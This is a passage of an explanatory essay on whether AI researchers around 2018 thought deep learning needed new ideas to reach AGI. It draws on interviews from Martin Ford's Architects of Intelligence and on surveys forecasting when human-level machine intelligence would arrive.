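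Dean named computing power as the other hurdle, and Google was designing its own chips partly for this reason. Years earlier, his team had trained a large network on unlabelled images from YouTube videos, and one of its units had come to respond to cats. Dean told Ford this was a sign that something interesting happened when researchers trained such models at scale.

Still, Dean didn't say that known methods would produce the model he wanted. He said researchers needed more computing power to train very large models and to test different approaches quickly, which suggests he didn't think they had settled on an approach. His answer doesn't show whether he thought the remaining work was mostly engineering or expected the experiments to lead to a new idea.

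### Ng and Li on what supervised learning left out

Ng thought the path to AGI was "very unclear". He first suggested that reaching it would probably take unsupervised learning. He said engineers showed a computer thousands of coffee mugs to teach it what a mug was, but no parent had ever done that for a child. He later listed other weaknesses of deep learning, including poor explanations, vulnerability to deliberately misleading inputs, difficulty with small datasets and a lack of causal understanding.

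Ng's doubts are notable because he had done a lot to promote scaling. He told Ford that he had proposed Google's deep learning team to Larry Page, the company's co-founder, because of a graph by Ng's student Adam Coates. The graph showed that the algorithms performed better with more training data. But apart from faster computers, more data and some very general progress, Ng saw no specific progress toward AGI. He evidently thought scaling was an excellent way to improve speech recognition or advertising, but wouldn't lead to general intelligence by itself.

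If AI ever moved closer to human-level intelligence, he expected a continued shift toward neural networks, with better training algorithms than backpropagation. He could see no candidate to replace the networks themselves. Some of his other answers seem to point to the third position. He hoped for something better than deep learning, and his company often combined it with older computer vision tools, though he used these hybrids for customers with little data.

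Li had also shown the value of scale. In the mid-2000s, computer vision researchers were testing programs on about 20 kinds of object and making little progress. She and her colleagues responded with ImageNet, which had 15 million images and 22,000 labels. But by 2018 she thought supervised pattern recognition was only a narrow part of intelligence. She described watching her two-year-old daughter on a baby monitor. The girl opened a sleeping bag that Li had altered to keep her in, then climbed out of her crib. This took vision, movement, planning and persistence, and Li said no AI could do anything like it.

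She defined the path to AGI as a search for algorithms beyond supervised learning, and wanted AI researchers to work more closely with brain and cognitive scientists. Her laboratory was studying how robots might learn by imitation. But she didn't say whether the new algorithms would be neural networks. When Ford asked whether deep learning would remain the foundation of AI or researchers would throw it away, she replied that science always advances by undoing its earlier work. She was sure that deep learning wasn't the answer to everything. Her answers are compatible with either the second or the third position.

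### How strong the case for new ideas was

Interviewees who thought something was missing most often cited the comparison with children. The comparison shows that the networks of 2018 learned inefficiently, but an inefficient method can still succeed if it gets enough data. LeCun acknowledged that the gap was smaller than it looked. A network already trained on millions of images of other things needed only a few pictures of cats to learn to recognise them, and a baby has also seen a great deal by the time someone first points to a cat. He thought the network lacked the baby's way of acquiring background knowledge without labels.

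The comparison is more convincing for physical tasks such as driving, where each attempt takes time and may damage something. Bengio's argument about unfamiliar situations is also stronger, since more examples may not help a program in a situation that none of them resemble. A supporter of scaling could answer that a large enough dataset would leave few situations unfamiliar. Ford didn't raise this objection with Bengio, so the book doesn't include his answer.

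Six of the seven deep learning researchers said that AI needed unsupervised learning or something very similar. Dean was the exception, though he too complained about the need to collect labelled data for every task. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence*, published on the same day as the book, reported that many of Ford's interviewees considered unsupervised learning the most promising next step.

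But Ford had encouraged this answer in four of the six interviews. Only Bengio and Ng brought up unsupervised learning before he did. With Hinton, Hassabis, LeCun and Li, Ford was the first to mention either unsupervised learning or the difference between how children and machines learn. These four could still have disagreed with him, and LeCun clearly had a long-standing research programme on the subject, but unprompted answers would have been better evidence.

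Like the researchers in Beyer's collection, several interviewees named gaps that they or their organisations were already trying to fill. Facebook was working on learning by observation, Bengio's institute on agents in virtual worlds, DeepMind on reinforcement learning and Google on powerful chips.

### Whether progress would come through neural networks

Ford told Ng that there seemed to be two camps, one expecting "neural networks all the way" and the other expecting a hybrid. In the book's introduction, he also contrasts deep learning researchers with those who wanted to bring in ideas from the rest of AI. The seven interviews mostly support this contrast. Hinton and Bengio rejected hybrids outright. LeCun doubted that machines would need much built-in structure, Hassabis wanted to reproduce symbol manipulation with new techniques, and Ng expected neural networks to become more important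 in the long term. Li and Dean didn't commit themselves.

Five of the seven expected progress to come mainly through neural networks, and none predicted that another approach would replace them. This is partly because Ford had grouped people by their attitude to deep learning, and these were the ones he counted as its leaders.

The contrast also depends on what counts as a neural network. AlphaGo, which used tree search, and the reasoning networks Bengio hoped for could each be called deep learning or a hybrid.

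A researcher could expect neural networks to last and still think the existing ones were not enough. Axios reported that few of Ford's interviewees thought deep learning would reach humanlike intelligence on its own, and most said something new was needed. Bengio said in one answer that he thought many of the concepts behind deep learning were "here to stay", but that "they're not enough to get us to AGI".

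## Architects of Intelligence: what researchers from other fields said

Several of the other 16 people Ford interviewed agreed with Bengio that deep learning was valuable but not enough for AGI. Bengio wanted neural networks to do everything, including reasoning, but at least five of these interviewees wanted to combine the networks with logic, explicit symbols or models of cause and effect. In *Architects of Intelligence*, Judea Pearl and Gary Marcus argued for this in the most detail.

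### Pearl on cause and effect

Pearl won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, largely for his work on probability in AI. He developed Bayesian networks, then spent the next 30 years on cause and effect. He told Ford that machine learning suffered from a "data-centric philosophy", the belief that a program can learn everything from data. His argument against it went roughly like this:

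1. A deep network fits a very complicated curve to a set of data points. Pearl called this "curve fitting" and said he meant it as a description, not an insult.
2. Data show which things occur together, but not which of them causes the other. Pearl said this would be true even of infinite data.
3. A program therefore needs some assumptions about causes before it can reach any conclusions about them.
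4. There are three levels of thinking: seeing, intervening and imagining. Imagining means answering counterfactual questions, such as what the world would be like if Oswald had not killed Kennedy. A program that only fits curves can't do this.
5. People use counterfactuals to invent things, form theories and take responsibility for their actions, so a machine with general intelligence would need them too.

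Suppose a survey of 1,000 people finds that 300 have both poor sleep and headaches, 100 have only poor sleep, 200 have only headaches and 400 have neither. One explanation is that poor sleep raises the risk of headaches from 33 to 75 percent. Another is that headaches raise the risk of poor sleep from 20 to 60 percent. Both explanations fit the survey exactly, because *P*(*A*, *B*) equals both *P*(*A*) · *P*(*B* | *A*) and *P*(*B*) · *P*(*A* | *B*). But they imply different results if a doctor cured everyone's poor sleep. The number of people with headaches would fall from 500 to about 333 if poor sleep causes headaches, but would stay at 500 if headaches cause poor sleep. A larger survey would give more precise percentages, but it wouldn't show which explanation was right.

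Pearl's remedy was the causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew the first ones around 1920, and Pearl turned them into a mathematical language computers can use. He wanted engineers to give AI systems a built-in template for storing causal models, so that the systems could test and revise them. People revised such a model when they learned that malaria came from mosquitoes rather than bad air, so a traveller to a swamp now takes a net instead of a mask. Pearl expected neural networks and reinforcement learning to be "essential components" of the resulting hybrid.

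Bengio also thought machines lacked an understanding of cause and effect, but he expected neural networks to acquire it by acting and observing the results. In the sleep example, a program that could improve people's sleep would soon find out whether their headaches went away. Pearl agreed in part, saying that children and scientists both learn about causes through "playful manipulation". But when Ford suggested that DeepMind's reinforcement learning might work the same way, Pearl objected that it could learn only about actions it had already seen. People can imagine the consequences of banning cigarettes even though, as he put it, nobody has ever banned them. The internal model of the world that LeCun wanted would be a possible answer to this objection, because a program could use it to predict the results of actions it had never tried.

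Pearl and the deep learning researchers therefore agreed on more than his criticism suggests. They disagreed about whether a network could learn the machinery for causal reasoning or engineers had to design it. The mathematics doesn't settle this, because it applies to a program that only observes and starts with no assumptions. A program that can act, or read people's explanations of what causes what, has more information. Pearl allowed that parents, peers or culture might supply a causal model, but said a mind would still need the machinery to use it. He was sure that causal reasoning was necessary for AGI, but not that it was sufficient, since it doesn't solve object recognition or language understanding.

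### Marcus on built-in structure

Marcus had told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that AI needed stronger techniques, without saying what kind. He was more specific with Ford. He wanted to keep deep learning for recognising patterns, or replace it with something more efficient that did the same job, and to add symbol manipulation and built-in knowledge. His argument had four main steps:

1. Neural networks generalise by similarity, so they do badly on cases unlike their training examples. A Google captioning program described a parking sign covered in stickers as a refrigerator filled with food and drinks.
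2. People also use abstract rules, which work even when nothing similar comes to mind. Someone who has never heard the verb "to rouge" still knows that its past tense is "rouged".
3. This ability appears in babies.
4. Animals have a lot of mental structure from birth or soon afterwards. A baby ibex can scramble down a mountainside within days, and it can't have learned by trial and error because a fall would kill it. Engineers should therefore build structure into AI systems instead of making them learn everything from raw data.

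The second step came from Marcus's early work with the psychologist Steven Pinker. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland had shown that a neural network could learn English past tenses and made childlike mistakes such as "goed". Marcus and Pinker found that children made these mistakes at different times and in different ways than the network did. They proposed that children use a rule for regular verbs and something like a neural network for irregular ones, so that knowing "sang" helps them remember "rang".

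For the third step, Marcus played seven-month-old babies two minutes of invented sentences that ended with a repeated syllable, such as "la ta ta" and "ga na na". He then played sentences made of new syllables. The babies looked longer when the pattern changed, as in "wo fe wo", than when it stayed the same, as in "wo fe fe". They couldn't have been matching familiar sounds, so Marcus concluded that they had learned the abstract pattern.

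In early 2018 Marcus published a list of ten things to build into AI systems. The list included the use of variables, the difference between a particular bottle and bottles in general, and the knowledge that objects move along connected paths. Ford asked whether an evolutionary algorithm could produce such structure automatically. Marcus thought this approach would be too slow, at least if researchers started from individual neurons, as they usually did.

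Marcus also doubted that more data would make up for the missing structure. He said adding data might make a self-driving car 99.99 percent accurate, which would still be much worse than a human driver and too dangerous for the streets of Manhattan.

LeCun had debated Marcus earlier on the day of his interview. He complained that Marcus criticised deep learning without contributing to it. But one item on Marcus's list, the ability to recognise the same thing in different places, was already part of LeCun's convolutional networks. LeCun thought building in more structure might be a useful shortcut until researchers found a general way for machines to learn by observation.

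Bengio said engineers could hardwire face recognition into a network, but that doing so would be useless because networks learn to recognise faces very quickly. He preferred to build in general mechanisms such as attention, which he called central to the success of machine translation. He expected common sense to emerge from learning, and compared the role of engineers in choosing a network's design and training procedure to that of evolution.

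This comparison weakens Marcus's fourth step. An ibex has no time to learn to climb, but a network's training could take the place of the evolution that produced the ibex's brain, as well as the learning one animal does in its life. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum told Ford that this was reasonable, but that evolution works differently from deep learning. Deep learning adjusts the weights of a fixed network, while evolution keeps building new structures.

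The researchers also disagreed about how babies come to understand objects. LeCun thought babies learn from observation that hidden objects still exist. Tenenbaum cited the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who had found that babies have a basic understanding of objects at two to three months. He concluded that the brain is prepared from birth to see a world of physical objects. But babies could have learned this in their first two months, so Spelke's finding doesn't rule out LeCun's view.

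### Tenenbaum's hybrid

Tenenbaum, who with Lake and Ullman had written the 2016 paper on machines that learn like people, thought deep learning was good at recognising patterns, but he called it "ridiculous" to think that all of intelligence could become a pattern recognition problem. He thought deep learning lacked the ability to build a model of the world from very little data, then use it to explain, imagine and plan. A child who has seen one giraffe knows what a giraffe looks like. Someone who watches another person swipe a touchscreen once or twice understands that the finger makes the screen respond.

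His remedy was probabilistic programming, which combines symbolic AI, probability and, increasingly, neural networks. A researcher writes a program that describes how something might come about, including the role of chance. To model how people understand one another, for example, the program might represent a person as having goals and beliefs and usually acting sensibly on them. Given a video of someone walking to a fridge, the computer works backwards to the person's likely goals. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each goal is proportional to how common it is multiplied by how likely someone with that goal would be to walk to the fridge.

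Working backwards like this can take a computer a long time. Researchers had therefore begun to train neural networks to make quick guesses that guide the search, much as AlphaGo's networks guided its tree search. Tenenbaum said that neural networks and probabilistic programs were coming to "look a lot like each other". A TechTalks review of *Architects of Intelligence* reported that he later led a team that built a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic AI, which learned new tasks from much less data than purely neural systems needed.

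### Language and common sense

David Ferrucci led the IBM team that built Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. By 2018 he ran his own company, Elemental Cognition. He thought deep learning was making remarkable progress in perception and control, but not in understanding. He gave the example of his seven-year-old daughter, who had to answer a school question about how electricity is produced. She found a phrase in her book about water flowing over turbines, then told him she could copy it but had no idea what it meant. Ferrucci said most language programs worked by similar text matching, though his daughter knew that she didn't understand.

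Ferrucci accepted that a neural network might in theory learn to understand stories, given enough examples of stories paired with their meanings. But nobody had such examples, because readers don't always agree on what a story means and seldom write down everything they understand. Next-word prediction, Hinton's example of learning without extra labels, might get around this shortage of data. Ferrucci could still have doubted that a network trained this way would understand anything.

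Ferrucci's own system combined neural networks with formal logic and continuous dialogue with people. In a documentary, he had predicted that a computer would be able to learn to understand on its own within three to five years. He told Ford this timeline was probably wrong, but still expected it within a decade or so. He didn't think the field was waiting for "some enormous breakthrough", since he believed he already knew what to build and needed investment and engineering to prove it. Even so, he belongs in the third position.

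Watson is a reason to be cautious about such predictions. Marcus hadn't expected any program of the time to win *Jeopardy!*, and Watson's victory revived his interest in AI. He later decided that the problem was narrower than it looked, because about 95 percent of the answers were titles of Wikipedia pages.

Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist who studied dialogue, thought deep learning systems missed the purpose behind what people say. In a passage that TechTalks quotes from *Architects of Intelligence*, she said these systems couldn't reason about counterfactuals or use common sense. She doesn't propose a remedy in that passage.

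Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI also considered common sense the main gap. His institute's programs did better on school science tests than any others in a public competition, but scored only about a D on a full test. They could represent a concept like photosynthesis fairly easily but struggled with a question about what would happen to a plant's leaves if someone moved the plant from a dark room towards a window.

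Ford told Etzioni that some researchers expected common sense to emerge from enough data and better learning methods. Etzioni replied that deep learning systems were statistical models built from matrices of numbers, and that he had seen no data to support the claim. He said he would be "very excited" if such data appeared. Etzioni was judging the evidence available in 2018, whereas Pearl claimed to have found a theoretical limit.

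Etzioni's remedy was Project Mosaic, a $125 million effort to give computers common sense. An older project, Cyc, had spent about 35 years collecting common-sense facts and rules by hand, with poor results. Etzioni planned to start with a test of common sense so that his team could measure its progress. He planned to gather the knowledge using machine learning and large numbers of volunteers or paid workers online. About 80 people at the institute were studying how to combine symbolic knowledge with deep learning.

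### Koller and Brooks on future breakthroughs

Daphne Koller, a specialist in probabilistic AI and co-founder of the education company Coursera, expected human-level AI to need "at least one, probably more, big leaps". She thought the main problem was that engineers trained each network for a single task and often had to redesign it for another. A person can learn to use a dishwasher in about five minutes because they already have general skills that apply, while a robot would take far longer. Koller hoped researchers could somehow combine models that include prior knowledge with networks that learn everything from data. She didn't say whether this would produce a better neural network or a hybrid.

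Koller called it a "fool's errand" to predict when the leaps would come. Someone might have a brilliant idea the next month or only in 150 years, and decades of engineering would follow. She also thought that researchers might not recognise the crucial idea, and that somebody might already have had it. The basic ideas of deep learning dated from the 1950s, and researchers returned to them repeatedly before engineers made them work.

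Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, said that dexterity and any sense of time or purpose were missing. He had recently assembled some IKEA furniture, which he said took about 200 different skilled movements. He estimated that a team working for months with one of his company's robots might manage a rough demonstration of one of them. A person using a cheap plastic grabber can do delicate work that no robot could match, so the difficulty wasn't only mechanical. Brooks also called every AI program "an idiot savant living in a sea of now" because none remembered its experiences from one day to the next or worked steadily towards long-term goals.

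Brooks proposed no remedy. He said nobody was working on these problems and that some things take hundreds of years. But he guaranteed that within ten years something new would replace deep learning as the leading topic in AI. Ford asked whether it might still be a neural network with a different algorithm, and Brooks said it might be, or it might be something very different.

### What would count against the critics

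Some of these objections are specific enough to test. In the table, "stated" means the speaker named the test or made the prediction, and "inferred" means it follows from the speaker's argument.

| Researcher | Result that would count against them | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Etzioni | Evidence that common sense has emerged in a deep learning system | Stated |
| Brooks | Deep learning is still the leading topic in AI in 2028 | Stated |
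| Marcus | A system understands language and uses common sense without symbolic logic | Inferred from his remark that he was open to another way |
| Pearl | A network without a built-in causal template correctly predicts the effects of actions it has never seen | Inferred |
| Tenenbaum | A neural network alone learns a concept from one example and uses it to explain and plan | Inferred |
| Ferrucci | A neural network alone reads about soccer and applies the ideas to lacrosse | Adapted from a test for his own system |
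| Koller | A network masters many very different tasks without any big new idea | Inferred |

The results would be hard to judge if the successful system used a mixture of methods, as Tenenbaum pointed out that AlphaGo did.

Some interviewees also suggested what would show that AGI itself was close. Etzioni listed a program that could handle very different tasks, such as playing board games and crossing the street, one that could learn from a single example, and a robot that could build a copy of itself. James Manyika, the chairman of the McKinsey Global Institute, suggested a machine that could go into an unfamiliar American home and work out how to make a cup of coffee. None of these tests requires a particular method.

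### The closing poll

Ford asked everyone for the year by which AGI would have at least a 50 percent chance of existing. According to the book's publisher, Packt, 18 people answered and five declined. Only two let Ford publish their names with their answers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the earliest date, 2029, and Brooks gave the latest, 2200.

| Year | Answers |
|---|---|
| 2029–2040 | 4 |
| 2068–2098 | 7 |
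| 2118 | 3 |
| 2168–2200 | 4 |

The mean was 2099. With 18 answers, one extreme date can move it by several years. Leaving out Brooks lowers it to 2093, and also leaving out the next latest answer (2188) lowers it to 2088. Leaving out only Kurzweil raises it to 2104. Late answers can move the mean further than early ones, because nobody could sensibly give a date before 2018, but there was no upper limit. If Brooks had said 3000 instead of 2200, the mean would have been 2144.

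The median is 2093, halfway between the ninth and tenth answers (2088 and 2098), and it would have been the same however late a date Brooks had given. By either measure, Ford's group expected AGI much later than respondents to most other surveys, whose results Ford said clustered between 2040 and 2050.

The exact years don't mean much. Eight of the 18 answers were exactly 50, 100 or 150 years from 2018, which suggests people chose round numbers. Ford called the poll a "very informal survey". The poll also adds little about methods, since most answers were anonymous and readers can't match them to the interviews.

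### How the 23 interviewees divide

The final table combines these answers with those of the seven deep learning researchers. Like the earlier classifications, it involves some judgement. It lists Nick Bostrom between the second and third positions because he wanted algorithms that could learn more from unlabelled data and noted that neural networks did little causal reasoning, but he didn't make clear which approach he favoured.

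Seven people are unclassified, though they may have had opinions about methods. Manyika's coffee test doesn't favour any method, and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson talked mostly about using technology to improve the human mind. Kurzweil's early date for AGI doesn't show how he expected it to come about. Daniela Rus and Cynthia Breazeal were leaders in robotics, and Breazeal and Rana el Kaliouby both built systems that respond to emotion, but this work isn't evidence of their views on AGI.

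The seventh, Stuart Russell, was one of eight people Ford named as likely to see deep learning as one tool among several. The others were Etzioni, Ferrucci, Grosz, Koller, Marcus, Pearl and Tenenbaum. If Ford was right about all eight, the third position would have eight supporters instead of five.

| Position | Interviewees | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current methods suffice | None | 0 |
| Unclear (1 or 2) | Dean | 1 |
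| 2. New ideas are needed within neural networks | Bengio, Hassabis, Hinton, LeCun, Ng | 5 |
| Unclear (2 or 3) | Bostrom, Brooks, Grosz, Koller, Li | 5 |
| 3. Another approach is needed beside or instead of neural networks | Etzioni, Ferrucci, Marcus, Pearl, Tenenbaum | 5 |
| No clear view, or not classified | Breazeal, el Kaliouby, Johnson, Kurzweil, Manyika, Rus, Russell | 7 |
| All | | 23 |

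## How answers differed by subfield, seniority and region

The people Ford interviewed disagreed about methods largely according to their field. The surveys covered more people, but they mostly let us compare when different groups expected HLMI. A group that expected it early didn't necessarily have more faith in existing methods.

### Opinions about methods

Müller and Bostrom compared which research approaches their four groups chose and found only one significant difference. Among the AGI conference attendees, 46 percent chose whole brain emulation, while none of the most cited authors did. Someone can favour emulation without expecting a new theory of intelligence, because engineers might copy a brain before anyone understands how it works.

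The lack of other significant differences is only weak evidence of agreement, because the groups were small. If about 40 percent of people across the two groups favoured neural networks, a gap between the 72 AGI attendees and the 29 most cited authors would have had to exceed roughly 21 percentage points to be statistically significant.

In Ford's book, the seven interviewees he introduced as deep learning leaders included all five who held the second position and none of the five who held the third. In the third group, Pearl had spent decades on causation, Marcus and Tenenbaum studied the human mind, and Ferrucci and Etzioni worked on language and knowledge. This division is partly circular, given how Ford had grouped them. It also doesn't show that researchers' fields shaped their opinions. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio kept working on neural networks when most other researchers had given up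 on them, so their opinions probably shaped their choice of field.

The two sources don't necessarily conflict. Each of Müller and Bostrom's groups contained several kinds of researcher, so subfields could have disagreed within every group even if the groups' overall answers were similar. Müller and Bostrom asked for each respondent's main discipline, but the largest category, "computer science", would have included both Pearl's field and Hinton's.

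### Dates by field

Walsh surveyed AI researchers, roboticists and the public between 20 January and 5 February 2017. The 200 AI researchers were authors from two general AI conferences. The 101 roboticists were authors from a leading robotics conference and fellows of a professional society. The 548 non-experts were readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public.

Respondents first judged which of 70 occupations were likely to be at risk of automation in the next two decades. On average, the roboticists chose 29.0, the AI researchers 31.1 and the non-experts 36.5. All three groups then gave dates for HLMI. Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, so the table can show both surveys together. It gives the median year for each group.

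| Survey | Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Thessaloniki conference | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| | AGI conferences | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| | Greek AI association | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| | Most cited authors | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Walsh, 2017 | AI researchers | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| | Roboticists | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| | Non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

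The four-year difference between AI researchers and roboticists means very little. Respondents could choose only 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" or "never", and Walsh estimated the medians by interpolating between these dates. If 40 percent of a group chose 2050 or earlier and 60 percent chose 2075 or earlier, the median would be halfway between the two dates, in mid-2062. If the shares were 38 and 58 percent, it would be 2065, so two people changing their answers in a group of about 100 could move the median by two and a half years.

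The gap of more than two decades between experts and non-experts is too large to explain this way. It may partly reflect how Walsh recruited the non-experts, who followed a link in an article about a program that had beaten top poker players and a report on jobs at risk of automation. But GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* also reports earlier dates from non-experts, in a survey of the American public. Even respondents with computing or engineering degrees gave earlier dates than the machine learning researchers of 2016, and their answers overlapped considerably with those of the public as a whole. A technical education therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make people cautious in their forecasts.

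*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites Walsh's results as evidence that experts outside machine learning had similar views on HLMI. The median forecast of its respondents was 2057, a few years earlier than Walsh's medians. The paper calls Walsh's question "almost identical" to its own, but his definition of HLMI was less demanding. The machine learning researchers expected a harder goal slightly sooner, so they may have been more optimistic than the comparison suggests.

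Attendees of the 2018 Human-Level AI conference were even more optimistic. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared them with attendees of the other two conferences, controlling for job role, gender and region of residence. The Human-Level AI group predicted about half as many years until a single system could do 90 percent of human tasks (the log-scale coefficient was −0.687, and *e*<sup>−0.687</sup> ≈ 0.50). The difference was smallest for narrow systems doing 50 percent of tasks, for which they predicted about 31 percent fewer years, and it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They were also more certain, with a shorter interval between their 10 and 90 percent dates.

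This group did not necessarily believe that scaling would be enough. The conference's sessions on brain-inspired and hybrid designs probably attracted many people who wanted more than larger networks. They may have expected researchers to find the missing ideas soon.

### Etzioni's poll of senior researchers

In March 2016, Etzioni polled Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are elected for contributions that usually span at least ten years. Hinton and Brooks were among those who replied, according to Walsh. His only question was about superintelligence, which Etzioni defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The counts below are calculated from percentages given by AI Impacts.

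| When do you think we will achieve superintelligence? | Share | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni presented these answers as evidence that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Dafoe and Russell objected that he hadn't asked about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" but still worried about superintelligence, because he thought people should prepare for serious danger well in advance. They added that the same data would support the headline that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

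They also argued that the poll's results were consistent with Müller and Bostrom's. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of HLMI to reach 50 percent, so most would presumably have put superintelligence more than 25 years away as well. In a response published with their article, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that his poll had provided "unique data".

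The poll gives little information about the threat, as Dafoe and Russell rightly argued, or about dates. "More than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 2500, so the Fellows could have been much more pessimistic than other researchers without the answers showing it. The 20 who answered "never" may have doubted that any method would work, or that anyone would go on to build something so far beyond human ability.

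### Seniority

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* used a regression to test whether seniority, measured as years since starting a doctorate, affected the HLMI dates respondents gave in the 2016 survey. The regression estimates the association between each characteristic and the forecast while holding the others constant. The outcome was the natural logarithm of the number of years until HLMI had a 50 percent chance of existing, so each coefficient *b* multiplies the years by *e*<sup>*b*</sup>. The table gives the main results from the paper, with the multipliers calculated from the coefficients.

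| Characteristic | Coefficient | Years multiplied by | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| More citations | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| More seniority | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| Fixed-probabilities question | −0.34 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| First degree in Europe, compared with Asia | 0.52 | 1.68 | 0.02 |
| First degree in North America, compared with Asia | 1.05 | 2.86 | Below 0.001 |

A *p*-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong if none existed. For citations and seniority it was close to one half, so the data provided no evidence that well-known or experienced researchers expected HLMI earlier or later than others. The data don't rule out a modest effect, however. Based on the published standard error, a researcher one standard deviation more senior than another might plausibly have predicted anywhere from 15 percent fewer years until HLMI to 42 percent more.

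Experience had seemed to matter much more when AI Impacts extrapolated from progress in each research area, because veterans' answers implied far later dates. That result is compatible with the regression, which used dates that respondents gave directly. Veterans may have seen slow progress over their careers but still expected the recent faster pace to continue.

Later data also showed no clear effect of seniority on forecast dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared job roles such as graduate student, academic and engineer, and found no significant effect on median dates in four of five scenarios. In the other, narrow systems doing 50 percent of tasks, researchers gave later dates than company founders, though the statistical evidence was weak. In the 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress*, neither citations nor years since a first degree predicted the forecasts.

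None of the surveys of the period compared junior and senior researchers' opinions about whether ideas were missing. The 2016 team collected respondents' seniority and asked some of them how much less AI would have progressed if algorithms had improved more slowly, but didn't publish a comparison. Ford's book doesn't allow one either, since nearly all his interviewees were professors, company founders or heads of laboratories. The closest evidence comes from Müller and Bostrom, who described the most cited authors in their survey as older and more senior than the average academic. This group was not significantly more or less likely than the others to tick "completely unknown" methods, but it had only 29 people, so the comparison could have missed a substantial difference.

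Views may have differed by generation. Students who started after 2012 had seen deep learning succeed repeatedly, while older researchers remembered earlier methods that had looked promising and then stalled. But the older group also included the pioneers of deep learning.

### The gap between Asia and North America

Region was the strongest predictor in the 2016 regression. If a researcher educated in Asia forecast HLMI in 30 years, the coefficient implies a forecast of about 86 years for an otherwise similar researcher educated in North America. That is a multiplier of about 2.9, though given the standard error it could plausibly be between 1.9 and 4.3. When the team combined each region's forecasts without adjusting for other differences between researchers, the Asian group's forecast gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for the North American group.

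"Region" here means the location of a person's undergraduate university, which the team used as a proxy for country of origin. Many respondents from Asia were studying or working elsewhere by 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* warns that this method may misclassify up to 20 percent of people.

The gap between the North American and Asian figures was much smaller for some occupations. The table gives the number of years until a 50 percent chance of automation. The ratio is the North American figure divided by the Asian one.

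| Forecast | Asia | Europe | North America | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 1.3 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 | 1.1 |
| All occupations | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 | 1.6 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* doesn't explain the regional gap. People in Asia may have been more optimistic about AI in general. In a 2022 Ipsos poll cited by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, 78 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. But the respondents were members of the public, and someone can think AI is beneficial without expecting it to advance quickly. General optimism also doesn't explain why the two groups of researchers gave nearly the same date for truck drivers.

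Respondents from different regions may instead have understood HLMI differently. Those educated in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years but to need 109 years to do the work of an AI researcher. The North American answers contain the same contradiction, but it is much smaller (74 and 124 years). The surveys didn't test why, but perhaps more of the respondents from Asia imagined a capable general assistant when they read "every task", and only considered the hardest work when the team asked about particular jobs.

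Prevailing opinion where researchers lived is a less likely cause. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recorded current residence instead of place of education, and residents of Asia didn't expect AI to advance sooner. The study's coefficients imply that they predicted waits 1.5 to 1.9 times as long as residents of North America did, depending on the scenario, though the team didn't test that difference for significance. Everyone in the sample had attended a conference in Stockholm or Prague, so the residents of Asia had all travelled to Europe and may not have been typical.

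The regional gap might also reflect differences in research area or employer, neither of which the 2016 regression included. Or researchers educated in Asia might have had more confidence in existing methods, which would make the gap directly relevant to whether new ideas were needed. No survey included a question that could distinguish these explanations.

The regional gap persisted in later surveys but looks smaller. In 2019, researchers educated in Asia predicted about 38 percent fewer years until HLMI than those educated in North America. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports 49 percent, but its coefficient of −0.472 implies 38 percent, since *e*<sup>−0.472</sup> ≈ 0.62. The paper also cautions that the result doesn't survive a correction for testing many characteristics at once, which makes it likely that some will look important by chance. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents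 educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents as a group.

Researchers seem to have been mostly unaware of these differences. AI Impacts reports that more than half of those asked in 2016 thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist.

### Who chose to take part

Differences between conferences may only reflect who attends them, since a researcher who expects human-level AI soon has more reason to attend a meeting about it. Walsh made this criticism of Müller and Bostrom's poll, noting that the AGI attendees were the most willing to respond and the most optimistic. Their answers influenced the result usually quoted from the poll, an overall median of 2040 for a 50 percent chance of HLMI. The AGI group's median was also 2040, while the medians of the other three groups fell between 2048 and 2050.

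Walsh's own sample has a different weakness. He sent questionnaires to roboticists until at least 100 had replied, but he didn't report in his paper how many had not.

In the 2016 survey, the researchers who didn't reply were more senior than those who did and had more citations, averaging 4,528 against 2,741. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted when respondents expected HLMI, so the missing replies probably didn't shift the forecasts much. They could still have affected the answers about algorithms and hardware, because nobody knows whether senior researchers held different views about methods.

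## The 2016 milestone forecasts against what happened

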